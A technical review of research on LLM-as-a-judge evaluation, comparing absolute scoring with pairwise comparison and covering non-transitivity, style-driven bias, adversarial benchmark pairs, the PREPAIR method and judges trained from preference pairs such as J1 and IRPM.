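| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Answer A beats answer B on accuracy and brevity, B beats answer C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A developer who saves money by comparing the other two answers only with A will rank the three C, A, B. Comparing the others only with B gives A, B, C, and comparing them only with C gives B, C, A.

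The same problem can affect leaderboards that compare every model with a single baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead used a round-robin tournament, in which GPT-4-Turbo compared each of 20 models with every other. The study estimated Bradley–Terry ratings from the results and compared them with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. The rank correlation was 0.854 when the ratings accounted for the strength of each preference and 0.844 when they used only the winner.

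A round-robin of 20 models requires 190 pairings. The paper also proposes a tournament that needs fewer pairings because it adds models to the ranking one at a time. Each new model needs about log₂ n rounds, where n is the number of models already ranked. With one pairing per round, 20 models would need about 65 pairings.

Kim and colleagues report transitivity of 97.60% for the 7B version of Prometheus 2 and 96.75% for the 8x7B version, compared with 95.70% for GPT-4. Before they were trained as judges, the base models scored 87.10% (Mistral-7B) and 90.45% (Mixtral). These figures appear to be the percentage of three-answer groups in which the model's preferences don't form a cycle. If so, choosing at random would give 75%.

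These percentages are easier to interpret next to accuracy. Suppose that the correct order of three answers is X, Y, Z and that the judge gets each pair wrong independently with probability e. A cycle occurs if it errs only on X and Z, or if it errs on both of the other pairs but not on X and Z:

P(cycle) = (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

On the in-house comparison benchmark, the smaller Prometheus 2 model is right in 93.25% of pairs, an error rate e of 0.0675. If the transitivity test used the same pairs, independent errors would produce cycles in 6.3% of groups, but the judge produced them in only 2.4%. Its errors probably fall mostly on pairs of answers that are next to each other in quality. Swapping two such answers makes the ranking wrong without creating a cycle, so high transitivity does not guarantee a correct order. The test was also fairly easy, because GPT-4 wrote the answers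 to deserve five different scores.

A count of cycles also doesn't show how much they distort a longer ranking. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes finding the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to make a judge's full set consistent, which is one for the cycle above. The paper separately measures how far a judge's verdicts fall short of reversing exactly when the answers swap places.

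### Contradictions between scores and comparisons

A judge can also score A above B and then choose B when it compares them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found conflicts between scores and comparisons in 23.32% of pairs judged by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model. They also counted a conflict when two scores were equal but the comparison had a winner, as with the two explanations of the blue sky, which both scored 4. Some of the 23.32% therefore reflects the coarse scale rather than opposite preferences.

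The researchers also found violations of transitivity in 15.22% of groups of four or five answers. These groups contain four and ten sets of three respectively, so the rate is not comparable with those for Prometheus 2. Most violations involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. The baseline method contributed to these violations because it judged each pair in both orders to control position bias and recorded contradictory verdicts as ties.

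This pattern is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose three answers deserve scores of 4.6, 4.3 and 4.0, and the judge calls any gap below 0.5 a tie. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third by 0.6. A judge with limited precision should produce some results like this.

TrustJudge addresses both problems by using the model's probabilities, without further training. For scoring, the judge uses a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and a program computes the expected score and converts it back to the original scale. For comparison, the program adds the probabilities of each verdict over the two orders. Suppose that the judge gives these probabilities:

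| Order | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B first | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The judge picks whichever answer comes first, so the baseline would record a tie. TrustJudge chooses A because the judge's preference for A in one order is stronger than its preference for B in the other. An alternative version uses the verdict from the order in which the text is more predictable to the judge.

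With these changes, conflicts between formats fell from 23.32% to 14.89% and transitivity violations from 15.22% to 4.40%. Some of the reduction comes from having fewer ties, whether or not the new preferences are right. Exact agreement with the reference verdicts also rose by 1.19 to 6.85 points, depending on the model, but that measure counts a tie as an error when the reference has a winner, so breaking ties at random would also raise it.

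*FairJudge* trains a judge so that its scores and comparisons agree. In the last stage, the judge produces several verdicts on the same answers, some as scores and some as comparisons, and a form of GRPO gives higher rewards to groups of verdicts that agree across the two formats. A judge could earn this reward by being wrong in both formats, so the earlier stages train it on labelled examples.

On the paper's own benchmark, the 8B FairJudge model's scores and comparisons agreed in 65.52% of cases, compared with 60.59% for its starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and 52.85% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. FairJudge's scores and comparisons still conflicted in more than a third of cases, even though the benchmark comes from the same process as the training data. The gain over the starting model reflects all three training stages, so it does not show how much the consistency reward contributed. Removing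 the stage that used this reward lowered agreement with human verdicts on a separate test set from 76.83% to 74.50%, which suggests that the reward did not make the judge less accurate.

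## Susceptibility to style and other irrelevant features

Style can also make a judge's scores and comparisons disagree. Tripathi and colleagues use the term "distracted evaluation" for a verdict that changes because of a feature unrelated to the criterion in the judge's prompt. For example, a judge asked to check only whether an answer follows formatting instructions may favour a confident tone. They argue that this happens more often in comparison than in scoring. When two answers of similar quality differ mainly in tone or length, a judge that has to pick one may decide on that basis, whereas a judge scoring a single answer has only the criterion to measure it against.

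*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with a job interview. An interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for an engineering post might favour Alice because she speaks more fluently, although Bob has stronger technical skills. The paper cites psychological studies from the 1970s in which people comparing options directly often relied on superficial features. But if Alice and Bob speak equally well, seeing both gives the interviewer useful context.

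A simple model makes the claim more precise. Let q be an answer's quality on the stated criterion, f the amount of some irrelevant feature, such as assertiveness, and w the weight that the judge gives to that feature. The judge prefers A to B if

(q_A − q_B) + w(f_A − f_B) > 0

The claim is that w, the weight a judge gives to assertiveness, is larger when the judge sees both answers. Suppose that w is 0.2 in scoring and 0.6 in comparison, and that A is worse than B by 0.5 points but one unit more assertive. A then loses in scoring (−0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3) and wins in comparison (−0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1). If both answers are equally assertive, assertiveness cannot affect the preference in either format.

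There is some direct evidence that other answers in the prompt affect a judgment. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and had the models rank the new set. The order of the two unchanged answers should have stayed the same, but when the replaced answer was last in the prompt, it reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When the replaced answer was first, the order reversed in 17.0% and 13.5% of cases, respectively.

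### Rewriting the answer that lost

The main experiment by Tripathi and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which six models answered 80 questions. The procedure had three steps:

1. The judge states its preference between two answers, either by comparing them or by scoring each one.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrites the answer that the judge rejected. The new version is more assertive, more prolix (wordier, with harder vocabulary) or more sycophantic (very polite and supportive). The rewriting prompt forbids any change to the facts, including wrong ones.
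3. The judge assesses the pair again. If it now prefers the rewritten answer, the preference has flipped.

The table shows the percentage of preferences that flipped. Each cell gives the figure for scoring, then for comparison.

| Judge | Assertive | Prolix | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.5 / 33.3 | 8.0 / 31.0 | 10.5 / 34.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.0 / 42.5 | 12.0 / 39.0 | 7.5 / 32.0 |
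| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.0 / 41.0 | 9.0 / 35.5 | 10.5 / 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5 / 25.5 | 8.0 / 35.2 | 10.2 / 36.0 |

On average, about 35% of preferences flipped in pairwise comparison and 9% in absolute scoring. All three kinds of rewriting had similar effects, and the larger models did no better overall than the smaller ones. Position bias is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers combined each judge's verdicts from both answer orders.

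The flip rates do not measure accuracy, because the test compares the judge's new preference with its original one, which may have been wrong, and doesn't use human labels. Some rewritten answers may also have been better than the originals. O3-mini is a much stronger model than Alpaca-13B or LLaMA-13B, two of the six that wrote the answers, and could have made their prose clearer while making it more assertive. A control in which o3-mini reworded the answers without adding any of the three features would have shown how many flips came from rewriting alone.

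These problems apply to both formats, so they do not explain the gap between them, but the coarseness of scores might. Suppose a judge scores one answer 6 and the other 5. If rewriting the second answer in a more assertive tone raises its score by one point, the answers tie, and it would need to gain two points to win. In a comparison with almost no ties, any stylistic effect large enough to overcome the judge's original preference produces a flip. Scoring could therefore have a much lower flip rate even if style had the same weight in both formats.

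Whether this happened depends on how the researchers read the scores. They describe using expected scores, which should flip more easily than whole numbers. But in their next experiment, they define ties as identical scores and find many, which suggests they rounded the scores or used only the most probable one, at least for that count.

### Answers of equal quality

For the second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues needed pairs with a known correct verdict, so they adapted IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions that a program can check, into 400 prompts, each with a question and three instructions. In one prompt, the question is how to pay taxes, and the instructions require exactly three paragraphs, three given keywords, and bullet points in one paragraph. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all the instructions, then a version with one of the three added features. The researchers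 prompted the judge to assess only the formatting and ignore length, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

| Ties (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 84.6 | 93.2 | 86.5 | 88.0 |
| Comparison | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

The judges almost never declared a tie in pairwise comparisons, although the prompt allowed it. They often chose the modified answer. Assertiveness swayed the larger models most, while the smaller ones often favoured prolixity.

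The high tie rates in scoring are weaker evidence that scoring resists style than they look, because a judge that gave every answer a 7 would tie on all of these pairs. A test also needs pairs in which one answer is better, because a judge that cannot tell answers apart will fail on those.

When two answers differ in quality, frequent ties are a weakness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and also compare them directly, with ties allowed in both formats. In 3,662 of 7,000 pairs, the scores tied although one answer was better by the reference measure of quality. GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs when it compared the answers directly, and its accuracy on them was 78.5%. A judge that rarely calls ties can thus detect real differences that its scores miss. It can also report differences that don't exist, as may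 have happened when Yagubyan's judges picked winners between answers to which they had given nearly equal scores.

### One to three broken instructions

Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs of answers with a known difference in quality. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three formatting instructions and others that broke one, two or three of them. The researchers then made only the faulty answers more assertive. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judged the pairs by absolute scoring and by pairwise comparison, and a verdict counted as correct if it ranked the answer that followed the instructions higher.

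Before the faulty answers were rewritten to sound assertive, evaluators identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the other answer broke more instructions. After the rewriting, accuracy fell sharply in pairwise comparison, mainly for answers that broke one or two instructions, but barely changed in absolute scoring.

This result is stronger evidence than the flip rates. The scores separated the good answers from those that broke the instructions but did not respond to tone, so they did not stay the same across tones merely because they were too coarse to move. However, the evidence covers only two judges, one kind of style and a criterion that a simple program can check. A confident tone is clearly irrelevant to whether an answer has three paragraphs, but it may be harder to ignore when the criterion is helpfulness.

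The judges were general models that gave no explanation before the verdict, so the results do not show how a judge that writes feedback would perform in either format.

### Raising a model's place on a leaderboard

A developer could exploit this weakness by making a model more assertive without improving its answers. Tripathi and colleagues simulated this with the six models in MT-Bench. They ranked the models by Elo rating, once using the judges' comparisons and once using preferences derived from scores. For each ranking, they then made the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive and recomputed the ratings.

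When Llama-3.3-70B compared the answers, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose sharply in the leaderboard. The changes were smaller when the same judge scored the answers, so the scoring leaderboard was harder to manipulate, but it seems to have been badly wrong from the start. Its bottom three were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. Since there were only six models, Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B must have ranked above GPT-4, a far stronger model. The researchers also rewrote different models' answers in the two formats, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable.

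### Pairs designed to mislead

Jeong and colleagues tested absolute scoring and pairwise comparison on LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction. Its adversarial part has 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks good but departs from the instruction. In the largest group, with 134 pairs, the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the different instruction, and for 47 more it wrote an unhelpful but attractive answer. The benchmark's developers made the last 46 pairs by hand.

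One instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while the worse one lists many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. When GPT-3.5 compared the two, it chose the list and praised its breadth, although the instruction asked for one example.

Humans marked one answer as better in every LLMBar pair, so a judge gains nothing by giving equal scores. The researchers also used expected scores here, which removes most ties. The test therefore avoids both problems with coarse scores. The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs and on the chat section of RewardBench, which has 358 ordinary pairs. Each cell gives the percentage for scoring first, then the percentage for comparison.

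| Judge | LLMBar, adversarial | RewardBench, chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.35 / 36.05 | 75.70 / 87.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.44 / 48.59 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05 / 68.03 | 91.90 / 96.09 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76 / 77.74 | 88.55 / 95.81 |
| GPT-4o | 87.77 / 85.89 | 90.22 / 93.85 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 48.90 / 39.19 | – |

Scoring was more accurate for every judge on the adversarial pairs, and comparison was more accurate for every judge tested on the ordinary ones. So the better format depends on whether the more attractive answer is also the better one. Comparison was also more accurate on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, by 5 to 17 points, but the researchers used printed scores and allowed ties, which put scoring at a disadvantage.

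GPT-3.5's 36.05% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the attractive answers misled it. Its 52.35% in scoring is close to guessing. Scoring mostly stopped it from favouring the wrong answer but did not enable it to identify the right one.

The gap was smaller for stronger judges, at 16 points for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for GPT-4 and 2 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap amounts to six pairs out of 319, too few to establish a difference. Tripathi and colleagues found no such pattern. Their 70B and 72B models were as easy to distract as the 3B ones, so size alone does not make a judge resistant.

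The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues used paraphrased prompts with GPT-3.5, its accuracy was 46.08% in scoring and 42.32% in comparison. The gap between the two shrank from 16 points to 4 because scoring got worse and comparison got better.

### Prometheus 2 and explanations that name the flaw

Prometheus 2 is the only judge in this test that was trained to write feedback. Its 7B version was almost ten percentage points more accurate when scoring than when comparing, so training the judge in both formats did not remove the effect. However, its scoring accuracy was only 48.90%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Comparison made this judge worse on adversarial pairs, but the result does not show that its scores are safe to use on them.

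The gap came entirely from the two groups in which the worse answer follows a different instruction. Accuracy was 54.35% in scoring and 33.70% in comparison on pairs built around GPT-4's alternative instructions, and 43.28% and 32.84% on pairs built around similar existing instructions. In each of the other two groups, comparison was correct on one more pair than scoring. Prometheus 2 therefore seems particularly poor at detecting in comparison that a good answer responds to the wrong request.

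Having judges write explanations mostly did not prevent such errors. When Jeong and colleagues had the judges explain themselves before choosing, accuracy in pairwise comparison fell from 36.05% to 31.66% for GPT-3.5, from 68.03% to 63.01% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 85.89% to 83.07% for GPT-4o. It changed by less than two percentage points for the other three general judges.

The researchers then used a prompt that asks for the strengths and weaknesses of each answer. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 40.12%, still about 12 points below its accuracy in scoring. Two of the researchers read the explanations for 100 of the remaining errors. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but chose that answer anyway.

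A judge can therefore identify a flaw in its feedback and still ignore it in its verdict. Ye and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Con-J, whose rationales became less consistent with its choices during training. However, the figure of 64 may overstate how well the judge understood the flaws. The prompt required it to list weaknesses for both answers, so it could list a true weakness without treating it as more serious than the others. The researchers did not report how often the judge named the flaw when its verdict was correct.

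### PREPAIR: separate critiques before a comparison

Jeong and colleagues developed a method called PREPAIR to keep the advantages of comparison without letting one answer affect the assessment of the other. It works with an existing model and requires no training:

1. The judge reads the instruction and the first answer alone. It writes a short critique identifying any serious failure to follow the instruction, but gives no score.
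2. It does the same for the second answer, without seeing the first answer or its critique.
3. The judge receives both answers and both critiques, and chooses the better answer on the basis of the critiques.

In the example about artificial intelligence, the critique of the list noted that it gave many examples when the instruction asked for one. The critique of the vacuum cleaner answer found that it followed the instruction. GPT-3.5 then made the right choice.

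The next table compares four ways of judging LLMBar's adversarial pairs. In the "joint critiques" version, the judge writes a separate critique of each answer, as in PREPAIR, but with both answers in view.

| Judge (%) | Verdict only | Explanation | Joint critiques | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.05 | 31.66 | 37.62 | 54.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.75 | 41.07 | 43.26 | 53.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.59 | 50.47 | 61.44 | 70.84 |
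| GPT-4o-mini | 68.03 | 63.01 | 68.65 | 78.06 |
| GPT-4 | 77.74 | 77.12 | 78.37 | 80.88 |
| GPT-4o | 85.89 | 83.07 | 86.21 | 86.21 |

The joint critiques are the best evidence for the claim that seeing two answers together distracts a judge. They have the same form as PREPAIR's critiques, but PREPAIR was about 9 to 17 points more accurate with the four weaker judges and 2.5 points more accurate with GPT-4. GPT-4o did equally well either way. The weaker judges evidently wrote more useful critiques when they could see only one answer.

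In PREPAIR, the judge still sees both answers when it makes its final choice. Since writing separate critiques helps anyway, much of the harm from comparison must occur while the judge is forming its assessment. This is hard to reconcile with the 64 errors in which GPT-3.5 had already named the flaw. Perhaps a separate critique presents the flaw as a failure to follow the instruction, while a joint list of strengths and weaknesses makes it look like one minor fault among several.

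Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48% over a comparison without explanations. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 40% to 50% would count as 25%. The six judges improved by about 11 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for GPT-4o (a difference of one pair) to 22 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

Two of the paper's tables give Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy as 48.59% in comparison and 61.44% in scoring, but a third gives 61.44% for comparison, which would reduce PREPAIR's gain from 22 points to 9. The third table's row is almost certainly the scoring result with the wrong label, because its figure for the largest group of pairs, 52.99%, is the one the detailed results list under scoring. Using 48.59% for Llama also reproduces the reported average gain of 24.48%, while using 61.44% gives about 19.4%.

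For Prometheus 2, PREPAIR raised pairwise accuracy from 39.19% to 48.59%, which is almost exactly the model's accuracy in absolute scoring but no better than guessing. Of the 30 additional correct verdicts, 22 came from the 92 pairs with GPT-4's alternative instructions. On the largest group of pairs, accuracy rose only from 32.84% to 35.82%.

On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, PREPAIR barely changed the accuracy of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. It lowered accuracy from 67.90% to 65.34% for GPT-4 and from 67.20% to 64.10% for GPT-4o-mini, although both judges remained more accurate than when they scored each answer separately. A developer would have to weigh this loss against the chance that some answers are misleading.

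PREPAIR also takes more computation, because judging a pair requires two critiques and a comparison, or three model calls instead of one. Each critique covers only one answer, so the judge can reuse it in other pairs. Comparing all 45 pairs of ten answers would take 135 calls with new critiques for every pair, but 55 with reused ones (10 critiques and 45 comparisons).

Telling the judge what to look for may work about as well as separating the answers. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write criteria for each instruction and then compare the answers by those criteria. Its accuracy was 53.92%, compared with 54.23% with PREPAIR and 58.31% with both methods together. A specific rubric might protect a judge such as Prometheus 2 in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

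### Newer judges and formatting

More recent studies have found strong effects of style in comparison, but they lack a scoring condition. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five general models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. The judges wrote their reasoning and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. Soumik measured bias as

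b = P(judge prefers markdown) − P(judge prefers prose)

which is 0 for a judge with no preference and 1 for a judge that always chooses markdown. A similar measure, with longer and shorter answers in place of markdown and prose, gives the bias towards length. For that test, the longer answer was about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was again a tie.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
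|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check this, Soumik had two human annotators judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

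Norman and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion about length. They tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's and some released as late as March 2026, and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The studies disagree because they measured different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers, in which length and quality vary together, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of length. Soumik held the content fixed, which is a better test of bias, but used only 50 artificial pairs.

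The evidence shows that style can still affect comparisons by the newest models, but neither study shows whether scoring would have reduced these biases. A judge that favors markdown in comparisons might also give it higher scores. The narrow gap for GPT-4o is a reason to repeat the LLMBar test with each new judge rather than assume the older results still apply.

A bias in individual comparisons does not necessarily distort a ranking of models. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt argue that pairwise comparisons show which models are more accurate. This could be true even if style decides many close pairs, as long as less accurate models do not have a more attractive style. The leaderboard experiment deliberately violated this condition by giving the assertive tone only to the lowest-ranked models.

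### Features that affect scores more

Some irrelevant features cause more trouble in absolute scoring than in pairwise comparison. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores influenced all six judges it tested. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores shifted substantially with the language of the answer but still ranked answers within a language correctly. M-Prometheus, which was trained on both formats, scored the preferred chat answer at least as high as the rejected one in 91.6% of English pairs, 91.8% of Russian pairs and 93.9% of Italian pairs.

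These preferences came from scoring each answer separately, so their stability does not depend on showing the judge two answers together. They are stable because both answers in a pair are in the same language, so any shift in the scores cancels out. Comparing scores across languages is risky, for example when setting one minimum score for answers in all of them.

People can also be more distracted when scoring answers than when comparing them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2024) found that human annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers but preferred more accurate ones when comparing answers in pairs. The judges on LLMBar showed the opposite pattern, as comparison drew them towards the attractive answer.

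## Scoring models trained from preference pairs

Some recent judges are trained on preference pairs but score one answer at a time. Preference labels are plentiful, whereas reliable scores for single answers are expensive to collect. Scoring also avoids position bias and having to compare every pair. Kim and colleagues had already found that Prometheus 2 gave better scores when they merged in a model trained to compare answers, but the other model in that merger had been trained on scored answers.

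Scalar reward models, which output a number without any feedback, have long learned from pairs. If such a model gives the preferred answer r⁺ and the rejected one r⁻, training minimises

−ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

which is the Bradley–Terry model applied to a single comparison. The loss falls as the gap widens. The number depends smoothly on the model's parameters, so training can adjust it directly. A judge that writes feedback prints its score as text, after a critique that can differ from run to run. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning. They sample critiques with scores, and reward the ones that put the two answers in the right order.

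### J1: the same pairs for two kinds of judge

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained judges that compare answers and judges that score them on the same 22,000 pairs, none of which were labelled by people. For 17,000 prompts from chatbot users, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse answer to the original. Many of LLMBar's adversarial pairs have the same structure. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reached a wrong result.

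Both kinds of judge are trained with GRPO. The pairwise judge reads two answers, writes out its reasoning, and picks the one it judges better. Its reward is 1 if the choice is correct and 0 otherwise. In a stricter variant, the reward is 1 only if the judge chooses correctly with the answers shown in either order.

For the scoring judge, the researchers split each pair into two prompts, so the judge never sees both answers together. For each answer, it reasons about what an ideal answer would contain, then gives a score from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal place. A program then compares the two scores and gives a reward of 1 if the better answer has the higher score. Scores of 7.5 for the better answer and 6.8 for the other earn the reward, and so do 3.1 and 2.0. The training data has no labels for what either score should be.

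The table gives results in percent on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs from benchmarks with checkable answers. "Strict" is position-consistent accuracy for comparing judges and the share of pairs in which the better answer got the higher score for scoring judges. "Undecided" is the share of pairs in which the verdict changed when the answers were swapped, or the scores tied. The "half credit" columns are calculated from the published figures. They give the average accuracy over both orders for comparing judges, and count a tie as half a point for scoring judges.

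| Judge | PPE, strict | PPE, undecided | PPE, half credit | JudgeBench, strict | JudgeBench, undecided | JudgeBench, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B, comparing | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54.4 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 54.9 |
| Untrained 8B, scoring | 42.9 | 25.1 | 55.5 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 59.8 |
| J1 8B, comparing | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 | 57.3 |
| J1 8B, comparing, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 26.0 | 58.5 |
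| J1 8B, scoring | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 8.0 | 61.7 |
| J1 70B, comparing | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 | 70.8 |
| J1 70B, scoring | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 | 60.0 | 16.6 | 68.3 |

By strict accuracy, the 8B scoring judge beats the best 8B comparing judge by 10 points on PPE Correctness and 12 on JudgeBench. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that scoring does better when consistency counts. Most of the lead comes from undecided pairs, because strict accuracy gives no credit for a reversed verdict. When undecided pairs get half credit, the two 8B judges are level on PPE Correctness, and the scoring judge leads by about three points on JudgeBench, or only 11 of its 350 pairs. At 70B, the comparing judge is slightly ahead on both benchmarks with half credit, even though it was trained without the consistency reward.

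A reversed verdict is also somewhat informative, because it marks a pair that is hard for the judge. On PPE Correctness, the 8B comparing judge with the consistency reward was right in 62% of the pairs on which its two verdicts agreed, while the scoring judge was right in 59% of the pairs it did not tie. At 70B, the figures were 78% and 75%. The scoring judge decides more pairs, but its decisions are slightly less reliable.

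Training seems mainly to have made the 8B scoring judge give fewer ties. Its tie rate on PPE Correctness fell from 25.1% to 9.4% and its strict accuracy rose by 11 points, but its half-credit accuracy rose by only three points.

Averaging the scores from several critiques, which Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test, removes many of the remaining ties. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 critiques per answer, the 70B scoring judge's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness, and from 50.6% to 65.1% on PPE Preference, a set of 10,200 human preferences. A majority vote over 32 comparisons gave the 70B comparing judge 73.7% and 67.0%. At 8B, averaged scores reached 60.7% and 60.1%, against 61.9% and 60.6% for majority votes. The two formats were within two points of each other in all four cases, with comparison ahead in three. Scoring used twice as many critiques per pair, since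 each answer needed its own 32.

The researchers later trained judges on both formats together. According to the conference poster for *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge trained this way outperformed both the comparing version and the scoring version. This agrees with the results for SFR-Judge.

### IRPM: comparing groups of sampled scores

In J1, one reward covers two scores, so a sound critique can go unrewarded because of the score it is paired with. If the better answer gets a 7, the reward is 1 when the worse answer happens to get a 6, and 0 when it happens to get an 8. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, reduce this element of luck by comparing each score with a whole group of scores. The name stands for Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling. Training on a pair has three steps:

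1. The judge reads the preferred answer alone and writes several critiques, each followed by a score from 0 to 10. It does the same for the rejected answer.
2. A program computes the mean score of each group. A score for the preferred answer earns 1 if it is above the rejected group's mean, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected answer earns 1 if it is below the preferred group's mean, and −1 otherwise. Output in the wrong format loses 0.5.
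3. GRPO normalises the rewards within each group separately and updates the judge.

Suppose the judge scores the preferred answer 9, 7 and 5 (mean 7) and the rejected answer 8, 6 and 4 (mean 6). The table shows the rewards under this rule and under two alternatives that the researchers tried. A score's win rate is the share of the other answer's scores that it is correctly above or below. The soft version replaces each win or loss with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where s⁺ is a score for the preferred answer and s⁻ is a score for the rejected answer.

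| Answer | Score | Mean rule | Win rate | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Preferred | 7 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Preferred | 5 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Rejected | 8 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Rejected | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Under the mean rule, the preferred group's rewards have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The normalised values are 0.71 for the scores of 9 and 7 and −1.41 for the 5. Training therefore discourages the critique that led to a 5 for the preferred answer and, in the other group, the critique that led to an 8 for the rejected one. Once every preferred score is above the rejected group's mean and every rejected score is below the preferred group's mean, all the rewards are equal, and training on the pair no longer widens the gap between the scores.

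The soft version follows the Bradley–Terry model most closely, but training with it collapsed. Raising the 9 to a 10 would increase its soft reward from 0.89 to 0.95, even though the 9 already beats every score for the rejected answer. The judge therefore kept spreading its scores towards the extremes. Song and colleagues add that normalising within groups amplifies the effect. The other versions all improved on the starting model, and the mean rule did best overall.

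The training pairs come from HelpSteer3-Preference, in which people also recorded how strong each preference was. The researchers removed the weakest preferences and very long prompts, which left about 21,000 pairs. They also required a margin of one point for the strongest preferences. In the example, only the score of 9 would then earn a reward of 1 for the preferred answer, and only the score of 4 would earn it for the rejected one. For an 8B judge, keeping the weak preferences lowered average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 72.9% to 70.7%, while adding the margin raised it from 72.9% to 74.0%. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and avoids being swayed by style. These results suggest that training on labels that show only which answer is better can push the judge too hard on close pairs.

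Judges that learn to score from preference pairs are nearly as accurate as judges that learn to compare. The best evidence on format comes from Song and colleagues, who trained both kinds on the same data from the same starting model, Qwen3-32B. The comparing judge averaged 77.7% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the scoring judge, IRPM, averaged 77.1%. The comparing judge was better on RM-Bench (84.3% against 79.6%) and worse on JudgeBench (71.1% against 74.6%). A scalar reward model trained on the same pairs averaged 71.6%. In a second test, with Qwen3-8B and equal numbers of sampled outputs in training, comparing judges scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than scoring judges.

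Averaging repeated scores helped here as well. With one score per answer, the 32B judge tied on 8.2% of pairs and had an average accuracy of 77.2% on four benchmarks. With two scores, the figures were 2.3% and 79.6%, and with eight they were 0.47% and 81.4%. Song and colleagues gave ties half a point, so the gain is not just an effect of counting ties as errors.

Critiques also improved the scores. An 8B judge trained to output only a score averaged 71.6%, while one that wrote a critique first averaged 74.0%. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, explanations had made smaller judges' scores less accurate, but those judges had not been trained to score this way. When GPT-5 read the IRPM judge's critiques without the scores and guessed what the scores were, its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual scores.

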